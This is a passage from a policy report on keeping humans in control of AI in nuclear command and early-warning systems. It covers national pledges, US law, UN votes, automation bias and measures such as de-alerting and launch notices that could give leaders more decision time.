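| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Not binding | States may report voluntarily |
| Statements in February and October 2026 | India | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political promise | Nobody outside the government |
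| National report, 2026 | Russia | A "decisive role" for human judgement in the nuclear field | Political promise | Nobody outside the government |

The three Western governments made the broadest promise of any nuclear-armed states, because it covers the information used to make a decision as well as the launch. The United States repeated it in its nuclear review in October 2022. The Trump administration reaffirmed the policy in May 2026, promising to keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions", but left out the words "all actions critical to". The omission may have been meant only to shorten the text, but having one person somewhere in the process could satisfy the new wording.

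The statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping is narrower, covering only the decision itself. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on it in the White House, told ChinaTalk that he would not call it an agreement. Each government published the same sentence in its own summary of the meeting. Vaddi still counts the statement as a success because China rarely commits itself to anything on nuclear policy. China's white paper a year later added that human control should prevent "unauthorized actions", a concern about weapons being used without an order rather than about leaders getting bad advice.

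In December 2024, Russia told the UN that it regarded human control as an important constraint on military artificial intelligence, but it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them. In its 2026 report, Russia promised strict oversight by its top political and military leaders. Perimeter is designed for when those leaders can no longer oversee anything, so the promise either does not cover Perimeter or relies on orders they gave beforehand.

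Pakistan supports the principle and wants every nuclear-armed state to endorse it. India's representative told a UN committee in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

### American law

In section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress said that the use of artificial intelligence "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" (quoted in Hays). The section lists three safeguards: how weapons function, how crews confirm that a message comes from a legitimate authority, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision.

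Vaddi thinks this goes further than the other promises. He reads the section as requiring a regional commander to act as well if the president delegated a decision to that commander. But the section concentrates on what happens after the president has decided, and Congress encouraged the use of machine learning earlier in the process, to combine sensor data and intelligence. The section is also a statement of policy with no penalty. Its main practical value is that members of Congress can question officials, demand classified briefings and refuse money if they think the Pentagon is ignoring it.

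Congress has passed one annual defence act since then. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the armed services committees of both houses had approved versions of the next one by early July 2026. Section 1638 is a statement of policy, which does not lapse when a new defence act passes, so it stands until Congress changes it.

### Votes at the United Nations

Mexico proposed the first General Assembly resolution on artificial intelligence in nuclear command, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists six nuclear-armed states among the opponents: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three nuclear-armed states abstained. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) call this outcome unsurprising in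 *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*.

The United States, Britain and France voted against a text on human control three years after promising such control themselves. One likely reason is the resolution's scope. As reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), it calls for measures to ensure human "control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, not just over decisions to use nuclear weapons. A government that wants software throughout its warning system could object to that scope and still mean its narrower promise about decisions on use.

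American policy on broader military uses of artificial intelligence has changed too. In 2024 only Russia and North Korea voted against a resolution on the subject in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. A year later the United States also voted against a resolution on the subject, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The resolution passed anyway and led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the talks as the first such meeting under the UN.

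The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty might have turned the separate promises of human control into a common one, since all five nuclear-armed states that the treaty recognises are parties to it. The conference ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). The national reports from the United States, Russia and France remain statements by each government.

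In December 2026, the 75 parties to a different treaty, which bans nuclear weapons, called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of those weapons. *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the meeting. The appeal therefore does not bind any of them.

### When a human approves what software prepared

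Suppose that software merges satellite and radar data and wrongly reports a large attack with 95 per cent confidence. It ranks the prepared strike plans and shows the president three of them, next to a clock counting down to the predicted loss of the silos. The president chooses one, an officer checks the president's code, and the crews launch.

This sequence is consistent with the Biden–Xi statement because a human decided to use nuclear weapons, and with the part of section 1638 on human action because people carried out the decision. Russia could say that human judgement had played the decisive role in a similar launch.

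Only the joint Western promise clearly covers the earlier steps, and whether it is kept depends on what "involvement" means. If the software's report went to the president without an officer assessing it, the United States would have broken the promise. If an officer had three minutes to review the report and press a button to accept it, the government could say that a human was involved, but automation bias and the lack of independent evidence could make that approval almost meaningless.

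None of the promises of human control addresses the deadline for the decision. A clock on the president's screen would accurately show the time left to launch the silo-based missiles before they could be destroyed. A different screen could show how many submarines would still be able to retaliate in an hour. Both displays would keep a human in the loop, but they would encourage very different decisions.

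The promises also leave unclear whether "the decision to use nuclear weapons" means only the first strike or every strike. Vaddi described a future in which a president approves a single option and autonomous weapons already in the region then find and strike their targets without further approval. No American nuclear weapon works like that today. McGuire thinks that a human must make the first decision, but that once a nuclear war had begun, people would delegate many later decisions, perhaps some of them to machines.

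Some of this gap is deliberate. McGuire calls the demand for no artificial intelligence in nuclear command "profoundly wrong", because he expects large benefits for early warning. A promise to keep software out of the informing stage would rule out a program that might recognise sunlight on clouds or match a rocket to a launch notice. He would keep the firm limit on the decision itself, where a machine adds least. This is a good reason not to ban the software, but it leaves open how officials should test it or show its uncertainty to a president.

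The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "woefully insufficient". It quotes Shanahan's warning that using artificial intelligence to combine different sources "may create false confidence" in the picture leaders see. Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) adds that there are no agreed definitions or ways to hold anyone to account, and that the nuclear-armed states have held no sustained talks on putting the principle into practice.

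A promise to keep humans in control would be difficult to verify. A rival can count silos in satellite images, but the images don't show how a program responds to a radar track. A government could change the program within hours, and sharing the code with a rival would help the rival attack the system. Outsiders have been unable to establish the human role in Perimeter, for example, because insiders have given conflicting accounts of it for more than thirty years.

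Kimball proposes a formal commitment by the major nuclear-armed states, regular reports from their militaries on the software they use, and independent audits. He also wants automated "firebreaks" that would block actions by artificial intelligence that could lead to nuclear escalation. These would need careful design, because one that misclassified a president's genuine order as a machine's action would weaken positive control.

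Audits inside a single country look more practical. An auditor with security clearance could check whether warning officers can still see each sensor's data separately, how often they reject the software's assessment in exercises, and whether the president's options include waiting. Congress could require such an audit under the policy it has already adopted, but other governments would have to take the results on trust.

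## Ways to give leaders more time

A government that plans to launch on warning sets its own deadline and could drop that plan without anyone else's agreement. Other measures would give leaders more time, improve the evidence or make a mistake easier to undo. The table compares the national choices with Blair's timeline, in which a president has about seven minutes to deliberate.

| Measure | Step it changes | What leaders would gain | Cost to deterrence | Could a rival verify it? |
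|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule out launch on warning | Removes the silo deadline | Hours or days | An attacker could expect to find the silos full | No |
| Lower missile alert levels | Launch | Hours or days | The same, plus a possible race to restore alert | Partly, if the change is physical |
| Retire silo missiles | Removes the silo deadline | Hours or days, unless the attack threatens leaders | An attacker would have far fewer targets to hit | Yes, by satellite |
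| Strengthen command posts and links | Conferencing and transmission | Confidence that an order can wait | None | Hardly |
| Prepare advisers and options | Conferencing | Perhaps a minute or two, and better questions | None | No |
| Fit missiles with destruct devices | After launch | About 25 minutes to undo a mistake | An enemy might learn to trigger them | Only by sharing secrets |

### Ruling out launch on warning

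The United States already says that it does not rely on launching under attack, so the next step would be to rule it out. Odom advised the Carter administration to cancel the option in 1979, but officials kept it and expanded it. According to the National Security Archive, Brown at first supported an attack with ICBMs alone, until Strategic Air Command persuaded him that the war plan's aims also required bombers and submarine missiles. A president who used the expanded option would have committed weapons that could safely have been held back.

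A president could easily break a rule against launching on warning. The briefcase would still contain large strike plans for use after an attack, and the president could order one early. Chambers and colleagues considered a secret change of policy that would leave adversaries uncertain, but saw a significant risk that adversaries would find out. If they did, or if the change were public, an attacker could plan on destroying the ICBMs in their silos. The United States could lose at most 400 warheads that way, less than a quarter of those it has deployed.

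### Lowering alert levels

Lowering missiles' alert levels, or "de-alerting" them, means changing them so that nobody could fire them for hours or days. Technicians might remove a part, or store the warheads elsewhere as China has long done. The United States already keeps its missiles aimed at the open ocean from day to day, so that an accidental launch would land at sea. This doesn't give leaders more time to decide, because crews can load real targets quickly.

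Military planners object that de-alerting could lead to a race to restore alert in a crisis. The Obama administration's 2010 nuclear review rejected lower alert rates for ICBMs because they would give an adversary a reason to attack before the missiles were ready again, and Chambers and colleagues agree. If the United States needed 24 hours to restore alert and Russia needed 12, and both started at once, Russian missiles would be ready 12 hours before American ones. Restoring alert would also bring nuclear weapons into the crisis earlier.

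That gap matters little to a president who means to ride out the attack, because restoring alert would only let the missiles leave before the incoming warheads arrived. It would not make the silos any harder to destroy. The objection is stronger if the missiles could not be made ready after the attack, for example because it had destroyed the warheads in storage. A timed lock inside the silo that delayed every launch by a day would avoid that problem.

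Bombers, which no longer wait on runway alert, already present a similar risk. In a crisis, the United States would disperse them and send more submarines to sea. Chambers and colleagues want the military to plan and practise these moves.

They also fear that Russia would be tempted to try a disarming strike while American forces were unready. But they judge elsewhere in the study that such a strike would almost certainly fail unless Russia could find the submarines at sea. De-alerting the ICBMs would not make the submarines easier to find. The fear is more reasonable if submarines are de-alerted too, or if so few are on patrol that losing one or two would matter.

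Another objection is that crews without a daily mission would lose their skill and might make mistakes when the missiles returned to alert. More exercises could reduce that danger but probably not remove it.

Chambers and colleagues were more open to de-alerting alongside Russia, but Russia had shown little interest and depends heavily on its ICBMs. They accepted that the question would be worth reopening if the risk of miscalculation rose or the security environment improved, but in 2019 they saw neither. Relations have since worsened, which makes the second condition more distant and favours keeping the option of a prompt launch. But the first condition may now be met, because miscalculation looks more likely now that New START has ended, Russia's warning satellites have deteriorated and China appears to be preparing to launch on warning.

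### Forces and command posts that can survive

The Obama administration considered a mobile ICBM to lengthen decision time but chose instead to replace Minuteman with another silo-based missile. Chambers and colleagues called mobility the most straightforward way to make the American force much more survivable. They recommended keeping open the option of a mobile version of the new missile, now called Sentinel, but acknowledged the cost and the American public's dislike of mobile missiles.

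They gave higher priority to command and communications, because a president who trusts the communication links to survive can wait even while the silos are under attack. The existing system suits a short, massive missile attack, but they thought a president was more likely to consider using nuclear weapons well into a conventional war. Most of the system also serves conventional forces, so by then an enemy would probably have been attacking it for days or weeks.

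The United States has not yet decided the future of Looking Glass, the mission of keeping an aircraft able to take over from Strategic Command's headquarters and launch the ICBMs. According to the Congressional Research Service, a study to inform that decision was under way in 2025, and Congress has since withheld some money from the Air Force until it submits a plan for buying an airborne command post.

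The public cannot tell how well the links would work. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD’s Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025) examined command after a nuclear attack, but the whole report is classified. Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, a study of Strategic Command's testing rules, argues that the testing methods may overstate the system's wartime reliability and so encourage a president to use nuclear weapons. Overconfidence could also lead a president to wait, relying on links that then failed.

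### What the Institute for Defense Analyses recommended

Chambers and colleagues expected better procedures and better-prepared advisers to bring the most benefit for the least money. They proposed a handbook for each nuclear-armed adversary, describing the adversary's weapons, the likely paths to nuclear use, and the decisions a president might face. It would be opened at the start of a conflict. Writing it would force departments to work through the questions in advance and learn what the current president wanted to know.

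They also wanted senior advisers to take part in exercises every year, with a former politician or a confidant playing the president if the real one was too busy. They warned that someone who has done only one exercise may lean on it too heavily in a real crisis, and that leaks about a poor performance could embarrass officials and weaken deterrence. They added that the conference itself should not pressure a president to decide.

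The study also recommended watching for signs of an attack before any launch. During the Cold War, teams across the government followed the daily routine of Soviet nuclear forces to spot changes. That practice has since faded. Reviving it could bring advisers together hours before a missile launch, though they might read too much into ordinary movements. Chambers and colleagues considered that risk manageable because the warning would start discussions, not a launch. The risk stays manageable as long as officials use such warnings only to prepare, not to justify striking first.

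Faster damage assessment after a limited nuclear strike would also help, since a president would want to know what the adversary intended and how allies were reacting. Some prompt conventional weapons could give a president an alternative to a nuclear reply, but a rival might respond to them by building more missiles.

Better warning sensors came lower on their list because they would be expensive and add little time. They thought new sensors should be designed mainly to meet the needs of intelligence, conventional operations and missile defence. In its 2026 budget, the Pentagon asked for far more money to track missiles from space than to replace its airborne command post. That fits their advice only if most of the tracking is meant for those three purposes.

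### Delaying or withdrawing an order

Bombers give leaders the most time to change their minds. In Blair's timeline, they release their first weapons at least eight hours after the Russian launch, and commanders can recall the planes until then. Ballistic missiles cannot be recalled, and around 1960 analysts at the National Security Council doubted that American policy would allow anyone to launch them on the evidence of a warning system alone, according to the National Security Archive.

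A destruct device would make missiles partly recallable by letting officials destroy them in flight. In Blair's timeline the first American ICBMs leave at minute 22, and a false alarm would become obvious at about minute 27, when nothing landed. With a thirty-minute flight, the missiles would reach Russia at minute 52, so officials would have about 25 minutes to destroy them. But Russian sensors would have detected the launch much earlier, and Russian leaders might fire back before they learned that it was a mistake. An enemy who stole the destruct code could also destroy missiles launched in a real retaliation.

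A president could instead order a strike for a later time, since the launch message specifies when to fire, and cancel it if no warheads landed. This would suit submarines, which lose nothing by waiting. But the cancellation might not get through, and crews would then start a war over a false alarm. Requiring a second message to confirm the strike would prevent that, though there would be no retaliation if nobody survived to send it.

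### The review of accidental-use safeguards

The United States has twice commissioned an independent review of its protections against accidental, unauthorised or mistaken nuclear use. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, chaired the first review, which reported in 1992. Andreasen (2024), in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, credits that review with more than fifty steps to improve these protections. Much of its report is still secret.

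NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) finds compelling evidence that the Pentagon carried out the committee's recommendation to put coded locks on submarine-launched weapons, finishing in 1996 or 1997. The committee also studied destruct devices for missiles and bombs, but the outcome is unclear. The locks stop a crew from firing without an order, but they don't stop a president from ordering a launch after a false alarm.

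Congress required a second review in a defence act passed in 2021. The review's aims include preventing mistaken use of nuclear weapons after a false warning, according to NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review*. NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* reports that the reviewers finished in 2024 and briefed Congress. Little else about the outcome is public, so outsiders cannot judge whether the review dealt with how little time the president has to decide or mostly with locks, codes and computer security.

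The Pentagon also has no plans for a new nuclear posture review, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's coverage of a Senate hearing, *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). A new review would have been an obvious occasion to announce changes based on the findings.

Unlike arms control, a review of this kind doesn't require a government to negotiate or let anyone inspect its weapons. NTI has held workshops on the idea with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan. Rivals would have to take the results on trust, but they would also be safer if the review made false alarms rarer.

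### Software that gives the time back

When software shortens an assessment, officials can use the saved minutes to think or to act sooner. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, argues that governments should use artificial intelligence to create time for decisions, not to rush them. A conference procedure could protect that time. For example, if software brought the president onto the line at minute five, the briefing could start then, but the head of Strategic Command would wait for the radars to report before making any recommendation to launch. The president could still decide earlier, but nobody would ask for a decision before the radars had reported.

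Exercises could test whether deliberation really gets longer:

**Share of time returned = extra minutes of deliberation ÷ minutes saved by the software**

Suppose a new program cuts assessment and conferencing by four minutes in an exercise, but the person playing the president deliberates for eight minutes instead of seven. Only a quarter of the saved time has gone to deliberation. Either other steps have taken longer or the order has gone out earlier. To tell whether extra deliberation time leads to better decisions, testers would need many runs with different people, with and without the program, including some with false alarms.

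The display could also keep infrared and radar results separate, show when the next sensor is due to report, and mark how uncertain each estimate is. A president who saw that infrared sensors indicated an attack, and that radar data were due in four minutes, would know that waiting that long could confirm or contradict the infrared warning.

Higgins also recommends that officials always be able to check the program against independent sources, and that warning systems keep working if the artificial intelligence fails. He suggests running several programs trained on different data. This helps more if the programs make different errors. If each of three programs is wrong once in 100 cases and the errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about once in 3,400. If a tenth of each program's errors are common to all three, the vote is wrong about once in 800. Even with different data, the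 programs would probably learn from similar simulations and so share some errors. A check by fixed rules or by a person reading the raw sensor data would be less likely to repeat those errors.

Machine learning may be most useful for identifying false alarms. Agahi suggests it could detect unusual readings from a faulty sensor. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. A program used only for this can do harm only by dismissing a real attack, so designers could have it flag doubtful tracks instead of deleting them.

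### A proposed risk assessment

The Pentagon would need a way to decide which of these programs to trust. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo by a fellow in a part-time training programme, proposes a standard risk assessment for AI used in nuclear command and warhead maintenance. It treats a program that models ageing warheads as less risky than one that supports warning or decisions.

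Under the proposed assessment, testers would use data close to what a program would handle in service to measure how often it invents information. They would study automation bias in operators who were tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also attack the system as an enemy might, for example with corrupted training data or misleading inputs, and observe both the software and its users.

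Several defence offices and the agency that builds warheads would write the framework. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's artificial intelligence office would apply it. Under the memo, the artificial intelligence office and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, where senior officials set priorities for modernisation.

The tests with tired operators would fill a gap, because most public experiments on automation bias use students, civilians or simple tasks. Nautilus Institute also found that Strategic Command's public testing rules do not cover the reliability of artificial intelligence. But the memo sets no error rate at which the Pentagon should reject a program, and Strategic Command would help judge tools it wants to use. An outside auditor with the power to delay a system would be a stronger check. The framework also would not measure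 whether a president gets more time, so an accurate program that led to faster launches could pass.

### What still operates between states after New START

Until New START expired in February 2026, it required two data exchanges a year, notices when strategic forces moved, and short-notice inspections, as Reaching Critical Will's *No More New START* sets out. Several older arrangements are separate from the treaty.

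| Measure | What it could add | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US–Russian launch notices | Certainty about tests | Working, according to Russia |
| Hague Code of Conduct notices | Certainty about tests and space launches | Voluntary; China not a member |
| Hotline and risk reduction centres | A chance to ask or explain | Separate from New START |
| Data exchange and inspections | A baseline for judging unusual movements | Ended |
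| Promises not to interfere with warning systems | More reliable warning | Mostly lapsed or never agreed |
| Limits on nearby ground-based missiles | Up to about 17 minutes of flight time | Ended in 2019 |

Launch notices reduce uncertainty about a launch but don't give leaders more time to decide. A Russian analyst quoted in TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026) explained that they let warning crews track a test instead of wondering whether it is an attack. He treated the notices as part of New START, but they also rest on a separate 1988 agreement. A month after the treaty expired, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that this agreement was working, according to РИА Новости's *Соглашение с США об уведомлениях о пусках ракет работает, заявил Рябков* (2026). The other side can use its sensors to check a notice when the missile flies. The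 notice still has to reach the people watching the radar, which did not happen in 1995.

China has no such agreement with the United States. *China rejects US 'political manipulation' over missile test notification* (China Military, 2026) reports that China warned some Pacific countries before its submarine missile test in July 2026, and that the United States said the warning came no more than two hours ahead. In August the United States and 40 other countries asked for at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests and space launches, including the type of missile, the launch area and the planned path. They argued that such notices "do not constrain any nation’s military development", as quoted in Gokce's *41 nations urge 24-hour advance notice for ballistic missile, space launches* (2026).

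Global Times' *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against ‘political manipulation’* (2026) reported that China replied that its notice had been a goodwill gesture and that it was not bound by the Hague Code, a voluntary agreement on missile launches. Eurasia Review's *More Than 40 Countries Urge 24-Hour Notice Before Ballistic Missile Tests* reported that the code has 140 members, including Russia, but that Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, like China, have not joined. RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026) reported that Russia criticised the request for 24-hour notice too.

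The US–Russian hotline and the risk reduction centres, which handle routine notices, did not come out of a formal arms treaty, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*, so they did not end with New START. Officials have to draft and translate the hotline's written messages, so it would be hard to use within seven minutes. It is better suited to a slower crisis or to explaining an accident at once. On the day the treaty expired, American and Russian officers agreed to resume high-level talks, which had been suspended since 2021, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *뉴스타트 만료 직후 미·러 고위급 군사대화 재개 합의*.

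Sharing warning data could add more time than any of these channels. Satellite data could give Russian leaders roughly twice as much warning as radar alone. Chambers and colleagues mention the long-standing idea of helping Russia improve its warning system. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a joint warning centre in Moscow, but it never opened. Russia would have little reason to believe American data about an American attack, so the data would be most useful for ruling out launches by other countries.

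The end of data exchange makes each side less sure what is normal activity for the other. When Russia had to report the movement of a missile, an American analyst could match the report to a satellite image. Without the report, the analyst or a prediction program is more likely to mistake routine maintenance for preparation for an attack. According to *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, Russia offered in 2025 to keep to the treaty's limits for another year, but without verification. Even if Washington had accepted, the offer would not have restored this information.

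An agreement not to interfere with warning and command systems would be harder to reach. New START barred each side from interfering with the satellites and other means that the other used to verify the treaty, but that ban has lapsed. A 1971 agreement with no expiry date still requires Washington and Moscow to tell each other at once about signs of interference with their warning systems that could create a risk of nuclear war, but it does not forbid the interference. Under a broader promise, commanders would have to spare satellites that also help enemy troops, and nobody could easily verify that a hacker inside a warning network was only spying. Satellites used only for nuclear missions would be easier to protect by agreement, but they would cost more.

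Limits on missiles based close to an opponent would give that opponent's leaders more minutes to decide. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, including the Pershing II. The United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of violations (Wired-Gov, *New START Expiry*, 2026). Inspectors could check such a ban again if both sides let them in.

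If rival countries kept their submarines far from each other's coasts, this could give leaders about 17 more minutes, based on the earlier comparison of 1,850 km and 7,400 km missile flights. But a government could prove that it was complying only by revealing where its submarines were, which would weaken the forces that allow it to wait.

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that old-style treaties probably cannot be rebuilt among three large nuclear powers, and that agreements on artificial intelligence in nuclear systems are more promising. Modest steps are plausible, such as comparing test methods or agreeing on what "human control" means. Governments are much less likely to let rivals inspect their warning software, and no agreement on software would restore the decision time lost when missiles are based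 nearby.
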